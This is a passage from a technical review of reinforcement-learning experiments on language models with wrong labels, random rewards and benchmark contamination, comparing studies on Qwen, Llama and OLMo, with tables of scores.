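| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| Training questions | 57,000 | 2,048 in mathematics and science | 12,769 | 800 |
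| Visits to each question | less than 1 | about 15 | 3 | at least 10 |
| Rollouts per visit | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Highest noise rate | 50% | 90% or more | 100% | 90% |

The number of visits is the most important row for memorisation. Lv and colleagues show 150 training steps with a batch size of 128, which covers at most 19,200 of their 57,000 problems, so no problem was repeated. Their scores show how noise affects general skill, but the model had little opportunity to memorise an answer.

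### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang started from a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built in 2025 from answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong. Shao and colleagues had trained the model on these answers as labels, and its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, came within 5% of its score after training on the true answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the labels at random and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise a right answer in a different format.

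To remove such labels, Zhu and Kang asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem and used a program to compare these answers with the supposedly wrong labels. GPT-5 then looked for equivalent forms that the program had missed. They discarded 16.4% of the dataset this way. If 16.4% of the labels were actually right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right labels only about 1% of the time, so some right labels may remain in the dataset. But Zhu and Kang checked 100 of GPT-5's final judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

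It is less certain that the right labels explain the earlier result. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average score over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all wrong. If the drop grows linearly between those levels, training on a dataset with 16.4% right labels should give a score only about 1.5 points higher than training on fully wrong labels. On MATH-500, however, the two papers' results differ by about 4 points. The right labels may have helped more than average, since they were answers the model already tended to give. Training on the uncleaned dataset with the same settings would have tested this better than comparing results between papers.

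Rahman and colleagues' labels have the same weakness, because they assumed that any answer the verifier rejected was wrong and didn't check further. If 16.4% of their planted labels were also right, a nominal noise rate of 70% would really be about 59%. The share of right labels could be higher, because a right answer that the verifier doesn't recognise is likely to be the model's most frequent "wrong" answer. But it could be lower, because they kept only questions on which the model had matched the answer key at least once in 16 attempts, which excludes many questions with a faulty key.

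This problem is probably worse for stronger models. Rahman and colleagues made the labels separately for each model, and a strong model's most common rejected answer is more likely to be right than a weak model's. Some of the difference they found between Qwen and Llama may therefore come from how many of the planted labels were actually wrong.

### What the errors cost

Zhu and Kang's model trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower than the cleanly trained one on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on AIME and AMC, two American school competitions. The loss grew with the noise rate, and Zhu and Kang conclude that no rate is safe. They are probably right about the trend, but the evidence at low noise rates is thin. They report the AIME loss with fully wrong labels as 10.0 points in one comparison and 11.4 in another, and that 1.4-point difference is about as large as the 1.5-point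 loss at 10% noise.

They also trained a model by rewarding any answer in the required format, right or wrong. It did about as well as the model trained on wrong labels, or better by up to 5.6 points. The wrong labels therefore taught that model nothing useful beyond the answer format.

More worryingly, when allowed several attempts, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. It scored higher with a single attempt. It had become more consistent at problems it could already solve, but had lost the ability to solve some others. Its solutions were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 after clean training.

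Lv and colleagues report much smaller drops in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% when trained with correct verdicts. With the verdicts inverted on 40% of the questions, it still peaked at 72.02%. At 50% the model did not learn, and Gupta and Joshi point out that theory predicts this when average J is zero. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters also tolerated 40% inversion, though it learned more slowly.

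These figures make the model look more robust than it is. Lv and colleagues also trained it with a reward for phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking the answer, and it peaked at 70.21%. Training with correct verdicts raised the peak by only 5.6 points above that, and inverting 40% of the verdicts removed 3.8 of those points, about two-thirds. Peak scores also overstate performance because they include lucky fluctuations.

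The same caution applies to the results of Rahman and colleagues. In most settings, test scores stayed close to the clean run when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama on the same subjects, and Qwen on the graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong.

A model can keep most of its gain and still score many points below a model trained on clean labels, if most of the gain never depended on the labels. Zhu and Kang's model also improved on its starting score with entirely wrong labels, as long as it had only one attempt. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to compare a model with its starting score or with the result of clean training. But the findings also differ at 30% noise, where Rahman and colleagues found hardly any loss and Zhu and Kang found a measurable one.

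### Random flips and the model's own mistakes

Gupta and Joshi argue in their survey that the findings differ because the studies that found tolerance used random flips, while the study that found serious damage used wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. In theory, such labels should do more harm because they are active from the start and always reward the same mistake.

The survey's explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Its only source on wrong labels taken from the model's own errors is Zhu and Kang, but Rahman and colleagues also used such labels, and they did little harm to Qwen. Random flips can also do serious damage. When Lv and colleagues inverted the verdicts on 30% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a smaller Llama model got worse only when at least half the labels were wrong, even though the wrong labels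 were its own most common mistakes. The two groups used different algorithms and model versions, which limits the comparison, but the difference between their results is the opposite of what the survey's explanation would suggest.

Llama may have collapsed because inverted verdicts reward anything that isn't the right answer, including unfinished or unreadable output. Suppose a share p of the questions has inverted verdicts and the model solves a share a of the problems it seriously attempts. A serious attempt then receives an average reward of p + (1 − 2p)a, while nonsense receives p. The difference is 0.14 for a model that solves 70% of problems with 40% of the verdicts inverted, but only 0.04 for one that solves 10% with 30% inverted. A weak model therefore gets little extra reward for serious attempts and could drift into nonsense more easily, and Llama was much weaker than Qwen even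 with correct verdicts.

If the type of error doesn't explain why Zhu and Kang's results differ from those of Rahman and colleagues, another difference in their designs must. The model family is unlikely to be the cause, since both used Qwen2.5-Math, in sizes of 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Repetition doesn't explain the difference either. Rahman and colleagues trained on fewer questions and repeated each about five times as often, so if repeating wrong labels caused the damage, their models should have been damaged more.

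The choice of questions is a more plausible explanation. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16, spread evenly over that range. The right answer therefore started with a probability of about one half on average, and all the wrong answers shared the rest. Zhu and Kang used questions that the model had got wrong. During training it received two and a half times as much reward from the wrong labels as another copy received from the right ones, so the wrong answers were much easier for it to reach. In their theorem about recovery from noise, Yang and colleagues assume that the right answer starts out ahead, which is probably often false for Zhu and Kang's questions.

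The size of the updates also differed. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for about 600 steps, and Rahman and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for 496 steps. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is about six times as large for Zhu and Kang, who also had no KL penalty to limit how far the model moved. Their model therefore had more opportunity to go wrong.

The two groups also measured accuracy differently. Zhu and Kang scored one solution per problem, which the model wrote by choosing the most likely word at each step. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 solutions at random and averaged their scores. Random sampling lowers the score of an untrained model because its answers are inconsistent, so a model can gain many points just by becoming more consistent, whatever the labels are. Rahman and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gain about 30 points on MATH-500 from training on eight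 questions. A loss of a few points from wrong labels is hard to detect alongside a gain that large.

The choice of benchmark alone probably doesn't explain the difference. MATH-500 may be contaminated for Qwen models, but Zhu and Kang found similar drops in accuracy on AIME and AMC, where half of the exams they used were newer than the model. Of these factors, question difficulty and update size seem the most likely to matter, but no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

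Qwen tolerated wrong labels in mathematics but not in graph puzzles, and this difference is equally hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, which included a lot of mathematics but few such puzzles. But after filtering they had at most 882 graph questions for Qwen, compared with 2,048 in mathematics. With the same number of steps, the model would train on each graph question about 36 times instead of 15. Less pretraining, more repetition and fewer other questions to learn from would all make wrong labels more harmful.

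Yang and colleagues' experiments come closest to a controlled comparison between types of error, because only the wrong labels changed. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks after plain GRPO. The model scored 24.8 before training.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

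Active labels did more harm at every noise rate. At 50% noise, they also did more harm with 4,000 questions, with a larger Qwen model and with a Llama model. The gap was about 6 points with each of these two models. This supports a weaker version of the survey's claim, namely that labels the model tends to produce are worse than labels it never produces. It doesn't show that active labels are worse than random flips, because Yang and colleagues did not test random flips.

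The fall to 21.7, below the untrained model's score, probably overstates the harm from a real answer key with the same noise rate, because Yang and colleagues' active labels could change along with the model's mistakes.

### Why inactive labels cost so much

The left-hand column of the table is more surprising, because the average score was 8.4 points lower with half the labels inactive than with 10% inactive. Inactive labels should only waste rollouts, so training with half the labels inactive should resemble training on the other 400 questions alone.

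The results don't support the explanation that the model scored lower because it had fewer right labels to learn from. As noise rises from 50% to 90%, the number of right labels falls from 400 to 80, but the score hardly changes. When Yang and colleagues used 4,000 questions with half the labels inactive, the model had 2,000 right labels and scored 40.5. In the run with 10% noise, it had only 720 right labels but scored 44.5. Rahman and colleagues also found that Qwen's mathematics scores barely depended on whether they trained it on eight questions or 2,048.

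Wasted rollouts could slow learning, leaving the model with less progress after a fixed number of steps. If this were the only effect, performance would decline steadily as the share of wrong labels rose to 90%, where only a tenth of the groups contain a right label. The KL penalty also still applies to questions without a reward, where it can only pull the model back towards its starting point, but with a weight of 0.001 its effect is probably small.

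A run without an answer key suggests why the scores level off. Yang and colleagues also trained the model to agree with its own majority answer, and it scored 36.9, a gain of about 12 points without any correct labels. The runs with 50% or more inactive labels gained about the same amount. The remaining 8 points apparently required correct labels, and these runs did not gain them even with 400 correct labels available.

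The model may make this last improvement in a sudden jump, and wasted rollouts may delay that jump until after training ends. Many of Yang and colleagues' scores do fall into two clusters, around 36 to 39 and around 44 to 45, and small changes can move a run between them. With their label-correction method, for example, raising one threshold from 0.05 to 0.075 lowered the average from 44.9 to 39.4. If results are this sensitive, chance may also have determined some of them, and the table gives only one score for each noise rate. Without a run at ρ = 0, or repeated runs at 10% and 50%, it is hard to know how much of the 8.4-point loss the inactive labels caused. In either case, the loss isn't memorisation, because a label that earns no reward can't be learned.

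Zhu and Kang got much worse results when they labelled each problem with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000. The model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training, even though they stopped after two epochs instead of three because pilot runs had collapsed.

Most of these labels must have been inactive, since a model is unlikely to answer 637 to a problem whose answer is 12, but a few would match a rollout's answer by coincidence. If the 16 rollouts for a problem contain five different whole numbers in the range, the chance that the label is one of them is 0.5%. In a batch of 64 problems, this happens about once every three steps. When only one rollout matches, it has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and the batch contains almost no other signal to outweigh it. The optimisers usually used for language models also rescale their steps according to the size of recent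 gradients, so a rare coincidence can move the model about as far as a full batch of useful rewards.

This is a calculation of what probably happened, which Zhu and Kang did not measure. It would explain why random integers did more harm than labels taken from the model's own mistakes, since those labels still rewarded complete solutions in the right format. It would also explain why Yang and colleagues' inactive labels did not cause a collapse. Those labels were improbable strings, which should have produced fewer chance matches, and there were always some correct labels to give the updates a direction.

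### Corrections that use only the reward

Zhu and Kang also tested whether a better algorithm could compensate for wrong labels without anyone having to find them. They trained with half the labels wrong and tried five variants of GRPO:

- Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.
- DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal, and lets a token's probability rise further before clipping stops it.
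- TIS (truncated importance sampling) adds to DAPO a correction for small differences between the software that writes the rollouts and the software that trains the model.
- SAPO makes the clipping adaptive.
- PGFC (policy gradient forward correction) adjusts the update for a known rate of verifier errors.

Of the five methods, only PGFC was designed specifically for wrong rewards, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. None of the five improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks, and none raised pass@k. All remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained with clean labels.

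Although PGFC failed here, Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected right answers in certain formats. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, and a stored wrong answer breaks this assumption. In the divisor example, a solution that ends in the stored 8 gets a reward of 1, just as a right answer does on a correctly labelled question. Knowing that half the labels are wrong doesn't show which ones are, so a formula that uses only the rewards and the overall noise rate has to treat the two solutions alike.

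Discarding groups with equal rewards may increase the effective noise rate. On a hard problem with a correct label, the model often fails in every rollout, so DAPO drops the group. If the label is instead one of the model's habitual mistakes, some rollouts will match it and DAPO keeps the group. Zhu and Kang don't report how many groups with correct and wrong labels their runs discarded, but the much higher reward on wrong labels suggests that the filter would keep a larger share of the groups with wrong labels.

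### Evidence from the training questions

Most of the results so far are scores on problems outside the training set, and such scores can't establish memorisation. A model could memorise hundreds of unrelated wrong answers and still solve new problems well. It could also learn a bad general habit, such as ending solutions early, and do worse everywhere without memorising anything. The shorter solutions and lower pass@k in Zhu and Kang's experiments look more like a bad habit than memorisation. Llama's fall to 0% under inverted verdicts must also come from something like a bad habit, because there was no single wrong answer to memorise and no question had come up twice.

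In Zhu and Kang's runs with all labels wrong, test accuracy peaked near step 200 and then fell. This timing does fit memorisation, because the first epoch ended at step 200 and the labels then began to repeat. But the accuracy of a model that gradually learns bad habits would also peak at some point, so the timing could be a coincidence.

Rahman and colleagues' result for Llama on mathematics is stronger evidence. Qwen's training reward fell as they replaced more labels, so Qwen matched the wrong answers less often than it would have matched the right ones. Llama's reward was nearly the same at every noise rate, but its test scores got worse at noise rates of 50% and above. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama fits wrong answers more easily than Qwen does.

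The choice of questions supports this conclusion. The right answers started with a probability of about one half on average. The most frequent wrong answer could have at most the remaining probability, and usually had less because other wrong answers shared it. To earn as much reward from the wrong labels, Llama must have become considerably more likely to give them. Right answers among the planted labels could explain some of the reward, but hardly all of it, since 90% of the labels were replaced.

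So Llama almost certainly learned the wrong labels for its training questions. It is harder to establish whether it memorised them in Feldman and Zhang's sense, which compares models trained with and without a given question. The labels were Llama's own most common mistakes, and rewarding these mistakes on 1,800 questions might have made it more likely to make its usual mistakes even on questions it had never trained on. Rahman and colleagues could have tested this by preparing wrong labels for extra questions held out of training and counting how often the model gave those labels before and after training. The fall in test scores suggests that at least part of what Llama learned was general.

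In Yang and colleagues' runs at 50% noise, the early rise in accuracy on mislabelled questions did not last, and accuracy on them later fell behind accuracy on the correctly labelled ones. A bad habit should affect both kinds of question, so the gap must come from the labels of particular questions. The model may have memorised wrong answers to the mislabelled questions, benefited from practice with the right answers to the others, or both. Even if the wrong labels were inactive, practice with the right answers would produce a gap.

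Yang and colleagues also plot the share of majority answers that equal the stored wrong label, which would separate the two effects. But with active labels, some answers match from the start, because the labels came from answers the model was already giving. A fixed list of wrong answers written before training would not have this problem.

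## Experiments with random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding each answer at random with a 50% chance. The model's MATH-500 score rose 21.4 points from 49.4%. Training on correct labels raised it 29.1 points, so random rewards produced almost three-quarters of that gain. Other rewards with little or no connection to the right answer also raised the score.

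| Basis of the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct label | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The score also rose with reward probabilities other than 0.5, eventually gaining 15 to 20 points at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001. At 0.001, with 16 rollouts per question, a question has only about a 1.6% chance of getting a rewarded rollout each time it is sampled, and the model learns nothing from it otherwise.

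When trained with random rewards, Llama tended to get worse, while OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, hardly changed.

Most of the answers rewarded at random were correct, but this does not explain why Qwen improved. Most of the unrewarded answers were correct too, and GRPO makes those less likely by the same amount.

The gain from training under random rewards can't come from memorised labels, because random rewards don't depend on labels. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that changing the answer key would leave this training unchanged. The gain must come from what the model already knew, the text of the prompts, the training algorithm or luck.

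### A useful habit

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions and then predicts what the code would print, although it cannot run it. Shao and colleagues call this *code reasoning*. Before training, 65% of the model's solutions to MATH-500 contained code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions in ordinary prose. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions containing code to as much as 95.6%.

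This change appears to have produced most of the gain. After 150 steps of random rewards, the model solved 78 more of the 500 test questions than before. It had switched from prose to code on 142 questions, and its accuracy on these rose from 23.9% to 69.0%, a gain of 64 correct answers. On the 268 questions that it answered in code both times, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%. The model was therefore using code reasoning more often but had not become better at it. The switch to code does not explain the whole gain, because accuracy also doubled on the 33 questions that the model answered in prose both times.

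A prompt can bring out the same habit without any training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a habit helps only if the habit makes the model's answers more accurate, which probably explains much of the difference between the model families.

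*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that an even odder prompt worked better. Putting a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text before the question raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, without changing the model's weights. The gain from random rewards was only two points larger.

The starting score of 49.4% is therefore a poor measure of what the model could do before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official or standardised ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under proper testing.

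Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found one cause of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning. The usual test wraps each question in a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The base model was never trained on such templates, and it scores much lower with one than without. Much of the gain only brings the model back to its score without a template.

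### Clipping and the choice of algorithm

None of this explains why random rewards should strengthen a habit, since on average they favour no answer. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which leaves common tokens more room to rise in probability than rare ones. With ε at 0.2, a token whose probability is already above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because the limit would be greater than 1. They first offered this as a conjecture, but in their revised abstract of February 2026 they make it the main explanation.

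To test it, they removed the effect of clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted the clip from the program. In the other two, they made a single update on each batch of rollouts, which never triggers the clip. On average, only the runs with clipping improved.

But the single-update runs may have stayed flat because they made only an eighth as many updates. Scores in the runs with the clip deleted varied greatly between random seeds (the seed fixes the random choices in a run), and some were high.

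Chen and colleagues used nearly the same settings and got almost the opposite result. Performance often improved in their runs without clipping and sometimes declined in those with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and on this basis they claim that clipping provides no learning signal.

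The calculation is weaker evidence than the unclipped runs that improved, because clipping can't have caused those gains. The calculation compares the sizes of the bias and the noise but not their directions. Over n updates, random noise adds up in proportion to √n, while a steady bias adds up in proportion to n. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise would therefore match it after 17², or about 290, updates if it always pushed in the same direction. It could take much longer, because the corrections to different tokens probably don't all point the same way and 17 is a lower bound.

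Chen and colleagues also rule out the related explanation that random rewards help by making the model more confident. The model's output became more predictable with clipping and less predictable without it, but accuracy could rise in either case.

In experiments by Oertell and colleagues, GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. This looks more like drift than a bias towards the model's habits, because Qwen's habit of writing code is useful and a bias towards it should help in every run. The two methods that follow the true policy gradient kept accuracy flat. This doesn't prove that GRPO's shortcuts caused the changes, since unbiased methods also drift and may look flat only because their steps are small.

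### Recall of test questions

MATH-500 has been on the internet for years, and Qwen may have seen the questions and answers during pretraining. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models the first 60% of each question and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the models, neither model completed any questions.

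The word-for-word matches are hard to explain without contamination. Recall would also explain why the gains depend on the age of the test. Qwen could complete 20% of the 2024 AIME questions when given 60% of their text, but none of the 2025 questions. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised its score on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points, but most of that gain disappeared on the 2025 questions. However, each year has only 30 questions, so 10.2 points is about three questions.

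Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, long expressions with random numbers that could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined accuracy. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical strength, since a strong model should have improved on the new problems too.

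This conclusion goes too far, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their absence from the pretraining data. Qwen's accuracy on them falls as the expressions get longer, so a model that does well on MATH-500 may still struggle to evaluate a ten-step expression to several decimal places. Code reasoning may also help less on these problems. The experiment does show that random rewards don't improve Qwen on every kind of mathematics.

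Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. As Qwen trained on wrong majority answers, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 questions fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo. The researchers traced the effect to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in that region raised or lowered Qwen's score on the benchmarks they considered contaminated.

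Some of this evidence would appear even if the model weren't recalling answers. A model that had become better at solving the questions would also assign higher probability to the correct answers, and the rise in full-text perplexity isn't specific to Qwen. The tests of the model's internals have a more serious weakness, because Yan and colleagues treat every question that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. They would therefore count an answer as recalled even if Qwen had solved the question by switching from prose to code.

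Yan and colleagues studied MATH-500 and MinervaMath because scores on these two benchmarks changed most. Yet in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen reproduced only one of the 272 MinervaMath questions (0.37%). If a benchmark with almost no detectable contamination also shows large gains, something besides word-for-word recall must contribute to them.

### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that a model gains from random rewards if it already answers most of the training questions correctly. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are right. With correct rewards, the right answers score above the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G. With random rewards, this total advantage is zero on average, so the amount lost is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half the answers are right and 1.75 if 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less, and its scores should also fluctuate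 less, which matches the smoother curves that Chen and colleagues saw in models with about 70% accuracy.

The argument explains the stability better than the gains. The formula is symmetric, so a weak model with two right answers out of 16 also loses only 1.75. More importantly, losing little of the useful signal doesn't explain why a model would learn, because the average push towards right answers is zero whatever the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues also prove that in a strong model, more of the loss comes from right answers that go unrewarded than from wrong answers that are rewarded, but this imbalance doesn't create a push towards right answers either.

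A Llama model that had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Its training then became unstable and its score collapsed. With clipping, it made a similar gain. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is probably also contaminated, did not gain as much. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on past AIME questions, which are much harder for it, its accuracy fluctuated over 20 epochs without improving.

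Contamination is therefore not enough to produce a gain. But the Llama result does not show that a gain is possible without contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the model's original version and its teacher were contaminated with MATH-500. The experiment also limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so a model that writes long solutions could improve just by finishing more of them within the limit.

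Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible. Random drift could lead a model towards writing code, recalling a solution or formatting its answers more tidily, and any of these could raise its score on some tests.

### The same rollouts for two checkpoints

In most of these experiments, a stronger model also writes better rollouts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its training data. Mao and colleagues separated the two effects using two checkpoints (versions saved during training) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens of *mid-training*, a stage that uses more carefully selected text.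 On newly generated school arithmetic problems, which the models can't have seen, the earlier checkpoint scored 2.5% and the later one 13.5%.

Mao and colleagues generated a set of rollouts from each of the two checkpoints and assigned the rewards by coin toss. They then trained both checkpoints on each set separately and repeated each of the four combinations 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

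| Author of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from the same solutions and rewards, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves and not from the quality of the solutions. Solution quality may still matter, since both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's solutions.

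The best scores give a very different impression from the means. In one lucky run, the later checkpoint gained 66.5 points, reaching 80.0% after training on rollouts from a model that could hardly do arithmetic. All 16 runs together gained about 72 points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average.

The gain from the later checkpoint's own rollouts is much sturdier. Without the best run, the mean would still be about 11.7 points.

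In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues used a later mid-training checkpoint and replaced each question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and put the answer on the last line. In the best of 32 runs with random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also replaced the instruction with random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run.

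This is good evidence that the training questions are not necessary, because a string of random tokens has no right answer to learn or remembered solution to recall. The instruction seems to matter because it prompts the model to write in the style of a worked solution, so chance updates can strengthen or weaken the habits it uses on real problems. Mao and colleagues admit that the mechanism may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing the next word.

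### Lucky runs and average runs

Mao and colleagues also used random rewards to test what checkpoints from across OLMo-2's training could learn. After 34 billion tokens, correct rewards added 0.4 points on average and random rewards added 0.5. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Mao and colleagues call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

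The last stage is much less clear than the others. The mean gain of 26.8 points comes from eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four can have gained at most about 3 points on average and may have declined. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. "Self-taught" therefore describes some runs of some checkpoints, and a single run with random rewards on a typical mid-training checkpoint is unlikely to produce a large gain.

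The best score also depends on the number of runs. If one run in 20 makes a large jump by luck, a set of four runs will include at least one such jump 19% of the time, and a set of 32 runs will include one 81% of the time. In some comparisons, Mao and colleagues compare the best of four runs with correct rewards to the best of eight with random rewards, which favours the random rewards.

A subtler problem with choosing the best run is that it adds information about the correct answers. Random rewards supply none, but an experimenter needs the correct answers to pick the most accurate of 32 trained models. Mao and colleagues avoid this in their formal definition by using the expected score and forbidding any selection that depends on correctness. Only the means meet that standard, although several of the paper's graphs show the maximum.

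The best runs can still show what a model could nearly do before this training, but they are weak evidence of what random rewards usually do. A model that reaches 80% through a few hundred updates with almost no consistent direction must already have had most of the necessary skill, because those updates could not have taught it arithmetic.

### When random rewards do harm

Drift can also make a model much worse. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 generated counting problems, in which the model filters and transforms a range of whole numbers and then reports, for example, how many are left. Three runs used the same problems, settings and seed but different rewards. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems when the model chose the most likely word at each step and, where Chaudhry reports it, when it sampled its answers at random.

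| Model | Most likely words | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| After correct rewards | 78.7% | |
| After rewards for giving a final answer | 63.7% | 60.3% |
| After random rewards | 47.7% | |

The model's score fell by 19.6 points when it was trained with random rewards. Clipping can't explain the drop, because Chaudhry made only one update on each batch of rollouts. Answers that exceeded the length limit can't explain it either, because their share rose only from 4.3% to 4.7%. The random updates most likely damaged a skill the model already had. This was a single run, and with another seed the model might have lost less or even improved, but the result shows that random rewards don't always improve a Qwen model.

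Rewarding the model for giving a final answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy by 17.8 points but lowered the other measure by 3.6. The untrained model often leaves out its final answer line when it samples at random. Training with this reward raised the share of sampled solutions with an explicit answer line from 77% to 99%. A researcher who looked only at sampled accuracy could easily mistake this change in formatting for an improvement in counting.

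### Random rewards as a control for label noise

Random rewards are a better baseline for the planted-error experiments than the model's starting score, as long as there are enough seeds to estimate a mean. In Shao and colleagues' runs, training on wrong labels raised the score by only 2.7 points more than training on random rewards, and the runs varied so much that this difference may be due to chance.

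Zhu and Kang also tried rewarding format alone. This is a useful second control because training with wrong labels also rewards complete answers in the right format.

Neither control detects memorisation, because both rely on benchmark scores. Random rewards only show which changes in the score can occur without labels: those from the model starting to use skills it already had, from recalling answers seen in pretraining, and from drift up or down.

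Random rewards could lead to memorisation only if the trainer stored and reused them, as it does a wrong label in an answer key. In their experiment with two checkpoints, Mao and colleagues stored both the rollouts and the rewards. If a run had gone through the same rollouts several times, the model could have learned to repeat the solutions that were rewarded by chance. Such memorisation would not explain the gains on new problems, which had no stored rewards.

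## Errors that occur naturally in answer keys, tests and self-generated labels

Experimenters who plant wrong labels usually choose the questions at random, but real mistakes are more common on questions that are hard or ambiguous. Language models tend to struggle with the same questions. If a model is also prone to the same mistake as the person who wrote the label, Yang and colleagues call the wrong label "active", and the model can earn rewards for matching it from the first epoch.

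The clustering is easiest to see when a model labels its own training questions by majority vote, with the answer it gives most often. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi put this share at 26% on MATH-500 and 73% on AIME 2024. There is less evidence on human errors. Zhu and Kang describe them as systematic and ambiguous, but do not report how often models make the same ones.

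The direction of the error matters too. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, whereas test suites mostly err by accepting wrong code. Rejecting a correct answer deprives the model of a reward but doesn't give it a wrong answer to memorise.

### Wrong queries in a Text2SQL dataset

In Text2SQL, a model translates a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The label is a query written by an annotator, and the verifier checks whether the model's query returns the same result. Suppose the question asks how many customers placed an order in 2020, but the annotator's query counts orders instead. The verifier then rewards the model for making the same mistake and not for correctly counting each customer once.

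Earlier audits had found errors in more than half of BIRD, a popular Text2SQL dataset. Zhu and Kang reviewed a random sample of 600 of its training items by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the check passed.

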